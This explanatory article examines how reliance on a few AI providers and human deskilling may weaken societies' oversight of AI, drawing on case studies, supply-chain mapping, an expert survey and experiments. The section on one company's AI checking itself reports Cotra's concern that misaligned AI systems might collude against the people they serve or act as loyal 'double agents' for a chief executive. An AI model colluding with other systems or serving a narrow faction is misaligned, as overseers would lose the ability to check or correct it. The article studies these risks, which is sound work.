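# Dependence on AI systems controlled by a few companies, and whether societies can still oversee them

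## What dependence on a few AI companies means, and what oversight needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now do a lot of work that once required trained people, from writing software to reading medical scans and choosing which tax returns to inspect. A small number of companies train the most capable models. Most users reach these models over the internet, as a service that the company can change, reprice or end. Dependence here means that a person, an organisation or a whole sector can no longer work properly without such a service. This matters for safety and government because the people who rely on a model are often also responsible for checking it.

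An accounting firm in Northern Europe went through the whole cycle on a small scale, with older software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm under the pseudonym AccComp. One of its units kept the books of other companies, including their fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, which lose value over the years. The firm's country has different rules for writing off that value in company accounts and in tax returns, so accountants have to track the difference every year. Until 2008 they did this by hand, which took long hours. Then the firm bought a program that calculated the write-offs and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The accountants were still legally responsible for the figures, so their job was now to check them, but over time they began sending the reports on unchecked. When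 the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the program suggested. She told the researchers that with such software "you don't really need to know that much yourself".

In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, because they wanted one uniform platform and had not realised how much the staff relied on the old program. Some months later the tax agency and the firm's clients began to ask about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the differences in depreciation, because the program had always done it and the accountants no longer knew that the step existed. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace the error, and its staff relearned the work by doing it in Excel.

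The evidence for this case comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. Nobody tested the accountants' skill before or after, so the evidence of what they lost is largely their own recollection. The program was also far simpler than a modern AI model. Because AccComp chose to give it up, the supplier was free to help. An organisation whose supplier had withdrawn the tool might not get that help.

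### Three forms of dependence

Dependence can mean that a person loses a skill, that an organisation loses the ability to work without a tool, or that many organisations rely on the same few suppliers. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Deskilling happens when a person or organisation loses an ability because a machine now does the work. Researchers look for it by measuring unassisted performance, which is how well people do a task without the AI. A lot of deskilling is harmless. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the example of calculators: slower mental arithmetic matters little when the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. People who can no longer do long division also don't depend on any one calculator manufacturer. The paper warns that large language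 models, the AI systems that read and write text, could cause people to lose reasoning, writing and judgment together, in areas where the models still make mistakes. This is an argument about risk, and experiments are needed to measure how much skill people have actually lost.

Individual employees at AccComp lost skills for years before the loss became a problem for the organisation. One accountant, the designated "key user" of the program, attended outside training and kept up with the rules while colleagues forgot them. When that accountant left soon after the change of software, the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge.

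As that departure suggests, an organisation can lose an ability even if no individual forgets anything. The US tax office, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), faces the same risk on a larger scale. About a third of its revenue agents, who examine taxpayers' books, and about a third of its tax examiners left between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the inspector general's figures in Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. The inspector general's office, TIGTA (2025), had already noted that Treasury leaders expected AI to help offset the cuts. But the people who understood the AI were leaving too. The agency lost about 40% of its IT staff in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

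Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined what this meant for the IRS's use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of that increase comes from late recording, since 43 uses began before August 2022 but were added to the internal list only in 2023 or later. One research unit alone lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, and the agency had no plan to fill the gaps. These figures don't show that the IRS needs AI to collect taxes, and 77 of the 126 uses were still in development. But the agency was losing both people who could do the work without AI and people who could evaluate the AI.

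An organisation can become locked into its AI tools even if it keeps its staff. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes "software production lock-in", in which a company or public body fits its development process, tests, knowledge bases and staff skills to a particular AI model or platform. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that changing AI supplier should cost less than moving off a conventional business application, because several suppliers offer comparable capabilities and code written with one model remains usable with another. Both papers could be right about different customers. A firm that uses a model to write ordinary code can probably switch, while one that has built years of testing around a single model will find it harder. Switching helps only if another supplier has spare capacity and is willing to sell it.

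Dependence on shared suppliers is harder to notice from inside any one organisation. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with financial regulation in the United Kingdom, argues that firms building their services on the same few models acquire a common dependency that no single firm can see or remove on its own. Every bank in a country might sensibly keep skilled staff and a second AI supplier in reserve, but a single failure could still reach them all if they had reserved the same supplier, or if it rented its computers from the same cloud company as the first. AccComp's software, by contrast, was a niche product, and the trouble stayed with one firm and its clients.

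### From chip to user

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model. The provider is the company that trains a model and sells or grants access to it. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the provider's service or through cloud companies it has licensed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines, though usually without getting the training data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

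Training and running such models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Most of it belongs to hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces the links from chip designers to the people who use the finished product. It defines an organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. An upstream company can withhold its inputs, which differ from layer to layer of the supply chain.

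| Layer | Examples | What it can cut off | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA and AMD (design), TSMC (manufacture), ASML (chip-making machines) | New supplies | As a rule, chips already at work in data centres |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | The machines on which providers train and run models, and on which customers may run open-weight ones | Models running on other people's machines |
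| Provider | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral | A closed model, for one customer or for all of them | Open weights that others have downloaded |
| Application | A company selling scan-reading or tax software built on a model | Its own product | The model underneath |
| User | A hospital, a bank, a tax office | Its own use | Anyone else's use |

Governments can intervene at any layer of this chain where the company falls under their jurisdiction, but they are also customers in it, and rather exposed ones. Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and extracted the ties they report among some 9,700 organisations. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most ties. When the researchers ranked the better-connected organisations by who supplies whom, the chip manufacturer TSMC was at the top, while US federal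 agencies and the US military were near the bottom. The method misses private deals, best covers the organisations around the 36 model providers where the search started, and counts a tie the same whether it is worth a million dollars or a billion.

One company often operates at several layers. Google trains its own models, rents out computing power and has invested in Anthropic, which is both a competitor and a customer. The documents link the two companies in 44 of the 48 months, through investment in 40 of those months and through the supply of goods or services in 34. A hospital that switched from Google's model to Anthropic's might therefore still rely on Google.

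As of December 2026, the leading providers of closed models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, finds that the number of model developers has risen and that prices have fallen. Both trends help buyers, but a lower price does not make it harder for a provider to withdraw a closed model.

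### What oversight needs

Oversight is the ability of people outside a system to see what it does, judge whether that is right, and correct or stop it. It requires access to the system, people competent to judge it, authority to overrule it, and a fallback so that overruling it doesn't cause too much disruption.

Two research groups have proposed closely related conditions for human supervision of a particular AI system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a supervisor can reduce risk only with causal power (an available action that would change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control (the freedom and attention to act, which dull monitoring work can wear away) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues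 (2026) divide supervision into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that people notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, people need permission, skill and a feasible action with acceptable downsides. They applied this scheme to four cases, including hiring and air traffic control, and found it useful for sorting out who was responsible for what, but did not measure whether it prevented any harm.

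Their hospital example involves an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist can override one result, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the vendor. Their scheme also counts retraining the model as a form of oversight, but if the model is closed, the hospital depends on the provider to do it.

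Outsiders can always query a closed model and examine its answers, but they see its weights, internal tests or usage records only if the provider lets them or a law compels it to. The best evidence on this comes from audits, in which someone the provider does not control examines the model or the provider. Information can also be missing about a government agency's own use of AI. GAO identified several AI-enabled tools for building criminal cases that were missing from the IRS's inventory, and more than a quarter of the inventory's entries lacked information on how the use would benefit the agency. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

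The accountants at AccComp could view the logic behind the program's figures, but they rarely looked. They lacked competence and, before that, did not feel they needed it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Experiments that take the AI away and studies of professionals at work both provide evidence on the competence that oversight requires. The two kinds of evidence should be kept separate, because a person who scores well alone in a laboratory may still approve everything without checking on a busy afternoon.

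Authority can come from a law, a contract or a job description, and the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's objections by default. Laws and contracts show who is allowed to intervene, but the evidence for whether anyone can is what regulators and customers have done when they objected to something. Formal responsibility is a poor guide to this, since AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for reports that they could no longer explain.

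A fallback is a tested way to keep a function running when the usual model is unavailable or people no longer trust it. It might be a second supplier, an open-weight model on the organisation's own machines, or staff who do the work more slowly by hand. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether an intervention is feasible depends partly on effort, delay and economic cost, and a fallback reduces all three. It has to be tested, and AccComp had not tried its own fallbacks, Excel and its accountants' knowledge, for seven years. The most direct evidence on fallbacks comes from cases where organisations lost access to a model, and from the record of open-weight models and public computing capacity. Measurements of concentration also matter because they help to show whether the alternatives are separate.

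Shared suppliers interfere most with this last requirement. If a regulator orders one hospital to stop using a faulty model, patients can go to another hospital in the meantime. If all the hospitals use that model and none has kept a fallback, the regulator still has the legal power to stop its use, but doing so without disrupting care is much harder.

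## Theoretical arguments that dependence weakens oversight

The accountants at AccComp first stopped checking their program's reports and later found that they no longer could. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained this pattern in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper on the people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching is hard because people's attention drifts within about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, and an operator who steps in during an emergency may not have run the process by hand for months. Bainbridge also noticed that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators who still had the old skills, which their successors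 would never have learned. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give their operators the least practice.

### Checking takes practice

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies similar reasoning to office work with AI. Its argument runs as follows:

1. To catch an AI system's mistakes in a task, a person needs skill at that task.
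2. People keep the skill by practising the task.
3. The better the AI system gets, the more of the task people hand over to it, and the less they practise.
4. So a better AI system leaves its supervisors less able to catch its mistakes.

The article's example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted. The lawyer may eventually lose the ability to notice when a necessary clause is missing.

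How much skill a checker needs depends on the work. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, even without being able to solve one, and a proof-checking program can confirm a mathematical result that no human reader could have found. A contract has no such test, so the person checking it has to know what a good one looks like. The argument that dependence weakens oversight applies best to work of this kind.

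Practice doesn't have to disappear either. Pilots regularly fly without the autopilot, and the article recommends that employers schedule similar practice for office workers. The conclusion depends on whether employers will pay for practice that the day's work doesn't require. The article asserts that in many cases supervisors could no longer do the work unaided, but gives no measurements.

Even a chemist who keeps all her skills through practice may be unable to tell whether a model that outperforms her is right. By the article's own figures, human experts answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. A GPT-4 model scored 39% in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. Bainbridge described a similar problem in process control, where a supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable when a computer decides faster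 than a person can follow.

Societies have always relied on specialists, which is an obvious objection to the argument that dependence weakens oversight. Few people can check the work of their surgeon or pilot. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also compare AI to aviation and medicine in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI experts. They point out that in those fields the public bears most of the risk, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing harm. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make that arrangement tolerable, but the equivalents for AI are either new or missing.

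Specialists can also check each other. A patient who doubts one surgeon can ask another who trained elsewhere and works for a different hospital. If both hospitals use the same AI model, a second opinion adds much less. Regulators face a related difficulty. According to the World Economic Forum article, the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

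### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how lost skill can stay hidden. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year with an AI model, and its staff review every one. The number of errors that get through is the number of decisions, times the model's error rate, times the share of errors the staff miss.

| Model and staff | Model's error rate | Share of errors caught | Mistakes that get through |
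|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, practised staff | 5% | 80% | 1,000 |
| Better model, out-of-practice staff | 1% | 20% | 800 |
| Better model after a faulty update, out-of-practice staff | 5% | 20% | 4,000 |
| Better model, practised staff | 1% | 80% | 200 |
| Better model after a faulty update, practised staff | 5% | 80% | 1,000 |

After the better model arrives and the staff fall out of practice, 800 mistakes reach the public instead of 1,000. If the staff stopped checking altogether, the total would only return to 1,000. A manager who watches the final count therefore gets no warning that the review has nearly stopped working. If a faulty update then brings back the old error rate, 4,000 mistakes get through.

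Whether the agency is worse off in the long run depends on how often this happens. If a fraction *p* of years are faulty, the agency averages 800 + 3,200*p* mistakes a year, which exceeds the original 1,000 only if more than one year in sixteen is faulty. With a reasonably reliable supplier, then, the agency makes fewer mistakes on average with the new model and less skilled staff than it did with the old model and skilled staff. If the staff had kept their skills, the average would be lower still, at 200 + 800*p*.

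Suppose ten agencies are in this position. In a normal year, 8,000 mistakes get through in total. If each agency has its own supplier and one supplier issues a faulty update, the total rises to 11,200, because nine agencies still let through 800 each and one lets through 4,000. If all ten share the supplier that issues the faulty update, the total rises to 40,000.

Sharing a supplier does not change the average number of mistakes, as long as every supplier is equally likely to fail. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected total across ten agencies is 8,320 mistakes a year whether or not they share a supplier. If they use separate suppliers that fail independently, at least one agency is affected about once a decade, and two or more are affected together in about 0.4% of years. If they share a supplier, all ten are affected together once a century on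 average.

The argument against the shared supplier is therefore that its mistakes affect all the agencies at the same time. An appeals office might cope with 4,000 wrong decisions from one agency by borrowing staff from the others, but if all ten fail at once, it has no staff to borrow. The failure may also take longer to notice, because no unaffected agency is left for comparison. On the other hand, one repair would fix all ten, and if the agencies chose the shared supplier because it fails less often than its rivals, the average number of wrong decisions would also fall.

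AI could also help people check AI. If a second model caught 75% of the first one's errors, and the out-of-practice staff caught 20% of the remainder, 200 mistakes would get through in a normal year and 1,000 in a faulty one, exactly making up for the lost skill. But the second model has to be good at spotting the first one's errors. If both come from the same provider and the faulty update affects both, the second might miss every error, and 4,000 would get through again.

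The example is crude because it treats the staff's catch rate as fixed. A faulty update might produce mistakes strange enough for even inattentive staff to notice, or plausible enough for practised staff to miss.

### Institutions that no longer need people

If practice protects against rare failures, employers could simply pay for it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to expect that many won't. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers have less reason to invest in human skill at it, even before the AI can do the job. The lack of skilled people then makes automation more necessary. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it is one part of a much larger argument:

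1. Governments and markets serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI that does the work instead reduces that need.
3. Competition pushes firms and states to adopt such AI, and those that hold back lose ground.
4. So institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have fewer ways to correct them.

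Dependence on AI can weaken oversight even if no AI system rebels. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), likewise classes the concentration of power and human "enfeeblement" as systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to the state's taxes, use of force and laws. Governments funded by taxes on their citizens' work have a reason to educate those citizens and keep them reasonably content. Rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could also become less accountable. Rulers also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, but automated forces under a ruler's control would obey. And if AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need AI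 to understand their rights.

Elections could continue, and politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. An oversight board could still meet, but its review of automated decisions might itself depend on AI.

Redistribution would not necessarily restore people's influence. If a government taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone a generous income, people would be comfortable. But they would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden to the government, since people would benefit from the economy only as long as the government served their interests.

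These effects depend on AI replacing most human labour, which has not happened. By the paper's own figures, labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-risk scenarios, observes that such scenarios combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did a large share of the work, states would still need them.

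Norway's history also weakens the comparison with oil states. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the economic need that helped create them, at least for some decades and in a country where most people still work and pay tax. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related objection that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those institutions face the same pressures as everything else. The disagreement is about how long formal rights last once people have little labour or tax revenue to withhold.

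The argument applies even if many companies own the AI, since a hundred competing providers could displace workers just as well as a few. Concentration would add a further problem, because if most tax revenue came from three or four companies, they would gain some of the leverage that taxpayers had lost.

### Buyers without an alternative

A government that wants to hold AI companies to account may also be their customer. Suppose a tax office wants its provider to announce every change to the model and let outside examiners test it first. The office can write both conditions into the contract, but to enforce them it needs a penalty that the provider takes seriously. A customer's usual penalty is to switch providers, which is harder to do when it depends on the current one.

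Switching providers is expensive for an office that is locked into one model. If unannounced changes cost the office $2 million a year and switching would cost $15 million (both figures are invented), then staying and complaining over a five-year contract costs $10 million, or $5 million less than switching. A provider that knows this can ignore the complaints. If no other company sells a usable model, the office cannot threaten to leave at all.

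The argument assumes only that enforcement requires a credible penalty, that leaving is the buyer's main penalty, and that leaving would hurt the buyer more than the broken promise does. The second assumption is the weakest, because a customer can also sue, and a government can also impose fines or change the law. But a lawsuit requires evidence, which may be inside the provider's systems, and a government that needs the service must consider whether a heavy fine would make the company withdraw it. Companies can also depend on governments, and one that earns a large share of its revenue from a single government would suffer badly if that government left.

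The number of alternatives can also shrink. A participant in the survey by Saeri and colleagues wrote that established companies can force out new AI developers by controlling computing power, making exclusive supply deals and bundling, while antitrust cases move slowly. Another reported that an AI start-up had struggled to get dedicated processors because the main cloud companies favoured their existing large clients. These are individual comments, and the survey did not measure switching costs.

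Many buyers do have alternatives at present. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. This is a good answer to the bargaining argument on price and quality, because a dissatisfied customer can switch to a company that offers better terms. But switching doesn't help where all the companies offer the same terms, for example if none of them lets a customer's examiners study the weights.

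### When one company's AI has to check itself

Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worries mainly about what would happen if the gap between the leading AI companies widened. Her argument starts from the need to use AI to defend against AI. AI systems now find so many weaknesses in important software that developers rely on AI to repair them fast enough. Auditors may come to need AI to catch AI-assisted fraud, and armies may come to need it to counter other armies' AI. At this stage, societies depend on AI in general, and a government could still use one company's model to check another's.

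That option might disappear if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then matter much more. Suppose one company is three months ahead. If some measure of ability doubles every year, the leader's score is about 19% higher than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's score is eight times as high. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a small lead at the critical time would quickly have AI far more powerful than anyone else's. We would then have to rely on "*Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", because no other model or ordinary human institution could keep that company's AI in check.

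Police and armed forces would depend on that company. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be relying on double agents. The company could instead refuse to sell its best model and keep it for private use, perhaps to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

Cotra acknowledges that the argument depends heavily on speed. If ability grows steadily, or if rivals can copy the leader's methods within weeks, the gap stays small. The argument also depends on how capable a model must be to check a stronger one. If checking is much easier than doing the work, a government could test a stronger model with a weaker one that it trusts. Otherwise, even an equally capable rival model might be an unreliable checker. Cotra notes that AI systems are likely to go through broadly similar training, and that badly misaligned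 ones might cooperate with each other against the people they serve. If they did, buying the checker from a different company would not help much.

Governments might also nationalise AI companies before one could overpower the state. A reader called Linch commented under Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would address the company's independence, but the public would then depend on an AI system controlled by whoever ran the executive branch. Linch considers that fairly worrying too.

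The obvious remedy is to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and thinks a tighter race would leave companies less slack for safety work. She prefers legal duties on the companies. Saeri and colleagues explain that when a developer slows down to take more care, it bears the disadvantage itself, while society as a whole benefits. More rivals would therefore strengthen buyers' bargaining position but might also leave them with less carefully tested models. Buyers could reward the more careful companies only if they could tell which ones those were.

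### How specialists rate the risks

The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some indication of how widely specialists share these worries. It is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

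Concentration of power ranked fourth by expected severity if current practices continue, with a mean score of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order of the four means little. The experts estimated an 18% chance that concentration of power would cause catastrophic harm (confidence interval about 12% to 25%). The estimate fell to 11% if governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" harm included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the lasting entrenchment of authoritarian rule. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included concentration of power, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

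Loss of human agency was not in the top five on either list. The survey defined it as people handing key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, which may leave people disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled". Overreliance, the risk closest to Bainbridge's concern, ranked twentieth by severity and eighth among top concerns. The panel was thus considerably more worried about who controls AI than about how it affects its users' abilities.

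The experts may still accept the arguments about skill and gradual disempowerment. Five years is short for either process, and the researchers acknowledge that their severity scale may suit security disasters better than gradual social change. One participant chose loss of agency as a top concern partly because they expected others to neglect it, and predicted that people would come to depend so heavily on vast numbers of AI agents that they could not "just turn it off".

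The high rating for concentration of power needs some caution too. The category also covered unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who worried only about inequality could have rated it highly. Many participants volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, and people who choose to answer a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most. The researchers also note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, says that technical safeguards on models may not be enough for problems such as market concentration, which may also require competition policy. The same panel rated competition between developers as at least as severe a risk as concentration of power.

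## Experiments on what people can do after AI help is taken away

If skill fades without practice, people who let an AI do a task should later do worse at it on their own. Researchers usually test this by randomly choosing who gets AI help. Both groups work through the same practice problems, then take the same test without AI. Because the groups are random, a gap in test scores too large to be luck should come from the AI and not from, say, weaker students choosing to use it more.

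Papers often report the gap between groups in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's *d*. If one group scores 0.2 standard deviations lower, its average member would be at about the 42nd percentile of the other group. If it scores 0.8 lower, its average member would be at about the 21st.

### Worse results without the AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 American adults online and gave them 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had supplied the model with the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57%, while the control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 74% (*d* = −0.45). The AI group also skipped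 20% of these problems, compared with 11% for the control group. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with AI could solve three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group.

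Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people and fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the control group 77% (*d* = −0.20), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In another experiment, 201 people answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The AI group got 76% of the final questions right and the control group 89% (*d* = −0.42).

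Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so some of the drop may have occurred because they were unwilling to try after an easy ten minutes. That would still matter for oversight, since people who can check an AI's work may not bother, as happened at AccComp.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and they then took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Practice and exam both counted towards their grades. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, while others also had a chat program similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Pupils with the chat program scored 48% higher in practice than those without it, but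 17% lower on the exam.

Those percentages are relative. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier and more detailed version of the paper by Bastani and colleagues, reports that the control group averaged about 32 out of 100 on the exam and the chat group scored about 5 points less. Pupils in the chat group did not think they had learned less.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that people learn at work. They paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could ask GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. On a 27-point quiz taken without AI, this half scored about 4 points lower than the control group, a gap the paper reports as 17% (*d* = 0.74). AI users were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four people in the control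 group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is close to what a supervisor of AI-written code has to do. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, but they suggest, plausibly, that the group without AI did better on these questions because it had run into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where the research took place, describes them as mostly junior engineers. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

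Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. They moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online experiments without such a check may underestimate the harm, because secret AI use makes the groups more alike.

### Null and mixed results

In *Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), Karny, Mayer and colleagues had 189 people play a game of catching moving objects on a screen. The AI, a path-planning program rather than a language model, suggested where to click next. One group played for eight minutes with the suggestions, then eight minutes without them. Their scores dropped when the suggestions stopped, but only to the level of players who had never had any.

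Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two comparisons. "Tool-removal cost" is how much having the tool changes performance at a given moment. The "epistemic transfer effect" is how much earlier practice with the tool changes later performance without it, compared with some other way of practising. Karny and colleagues' players had a removal cost but no detectable transfer effect. A manager whose staff slow down during an AI outage has observed only a removal cost, which would appear even if nobody's skill had changed.

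Karny and colleagues suspect that their game gave players little thinking to delegate to the AI, and that a more strategic task would produce more reliance. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used such a task, the board game Othello, in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. They compared 111 people who could consult GPT-5.5 with 100 who played alone. The model's instructions included the best next move, which it would reveal on request. Players who could consult it finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those who played alone. On two later boards without AI, the groups performed almost equally, with the AI group holding 0.25 more discs (*d* = 0.08).

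The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 fewer discs to 1.09 more. Its lower end is a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations. The result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the programmers', but it doesn't rule out one about as small as the loss in Liu and colleagues' repeat. The AI group also had to send the assistant at least five messages, which may have made them more engaged than ordinary users.

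Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order. Those who asked for AI help in the middle phase later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to, so this comparison can't show that the AI caused the difference. The same problem affects *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier puzzle experiment by the same group, in which heavy AI users did worse than comparable peers.

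Wu, Belem and colleagues randomly assigned the penalty for asking an AI for help. One group had no AI, and the other two lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point for each request. The low-penalty group asked about twice as often as the high-penalty group. The final test provided weak evidence of harm. All three groups were equally accurate. The low-penalty group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no AI, but the high-penalty group was the fastest at 87.

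A few results suggest that AI help can instead improve later unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the field and includes a supervised trial with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later.

| Experiment | People compared | Task and AI | Gap without AI, in standard deviations |
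|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, original | 305 | Fractions, GPT-5 | −0.45 (probably inflated) |
| Liu and colleagues, repeat | 585 | Fractions, GPT-5 | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | SAT questions, GPT-5 | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000, in three groups | School mathematics, GPT-4 chat | About −0.2 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | New Python library, GPT-4o | −0.74 |
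| Karny and colleagues | 96 | Catching game, path planner | No detectable difference |
| Li and colleagues | 211 | Othello, GPT-5.5 | +0.08 |
| Trial in Fan's review | 211 | Learning task, AI assistant | +0.27 |

The figure for the Turkish school is the exam gap divided by the spread of the control group's marks. That figure and the one from the repeat of the fractions experiment are both around 0.2, and they come from the two largest samples. The largest loss comes from the smallest experiment, which was Shen and Tamkin's. Effects measured in small experiments are often exaggerated, and Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, had shown a gap of 1.7. Their programmers were also learning something entirely new, so they had more to miss by delegating.

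### Whether it matters who does the thinking

Fan suggests that the results differ because some kinds of help leave the thinking to the person and others replace it. The review separates the kind of help offered, such as answers, hints or feedback, from the share of the mental work that people do. Researchers can assign the kind of help at random, but participants then decide for themselves how much thinking to hand over.

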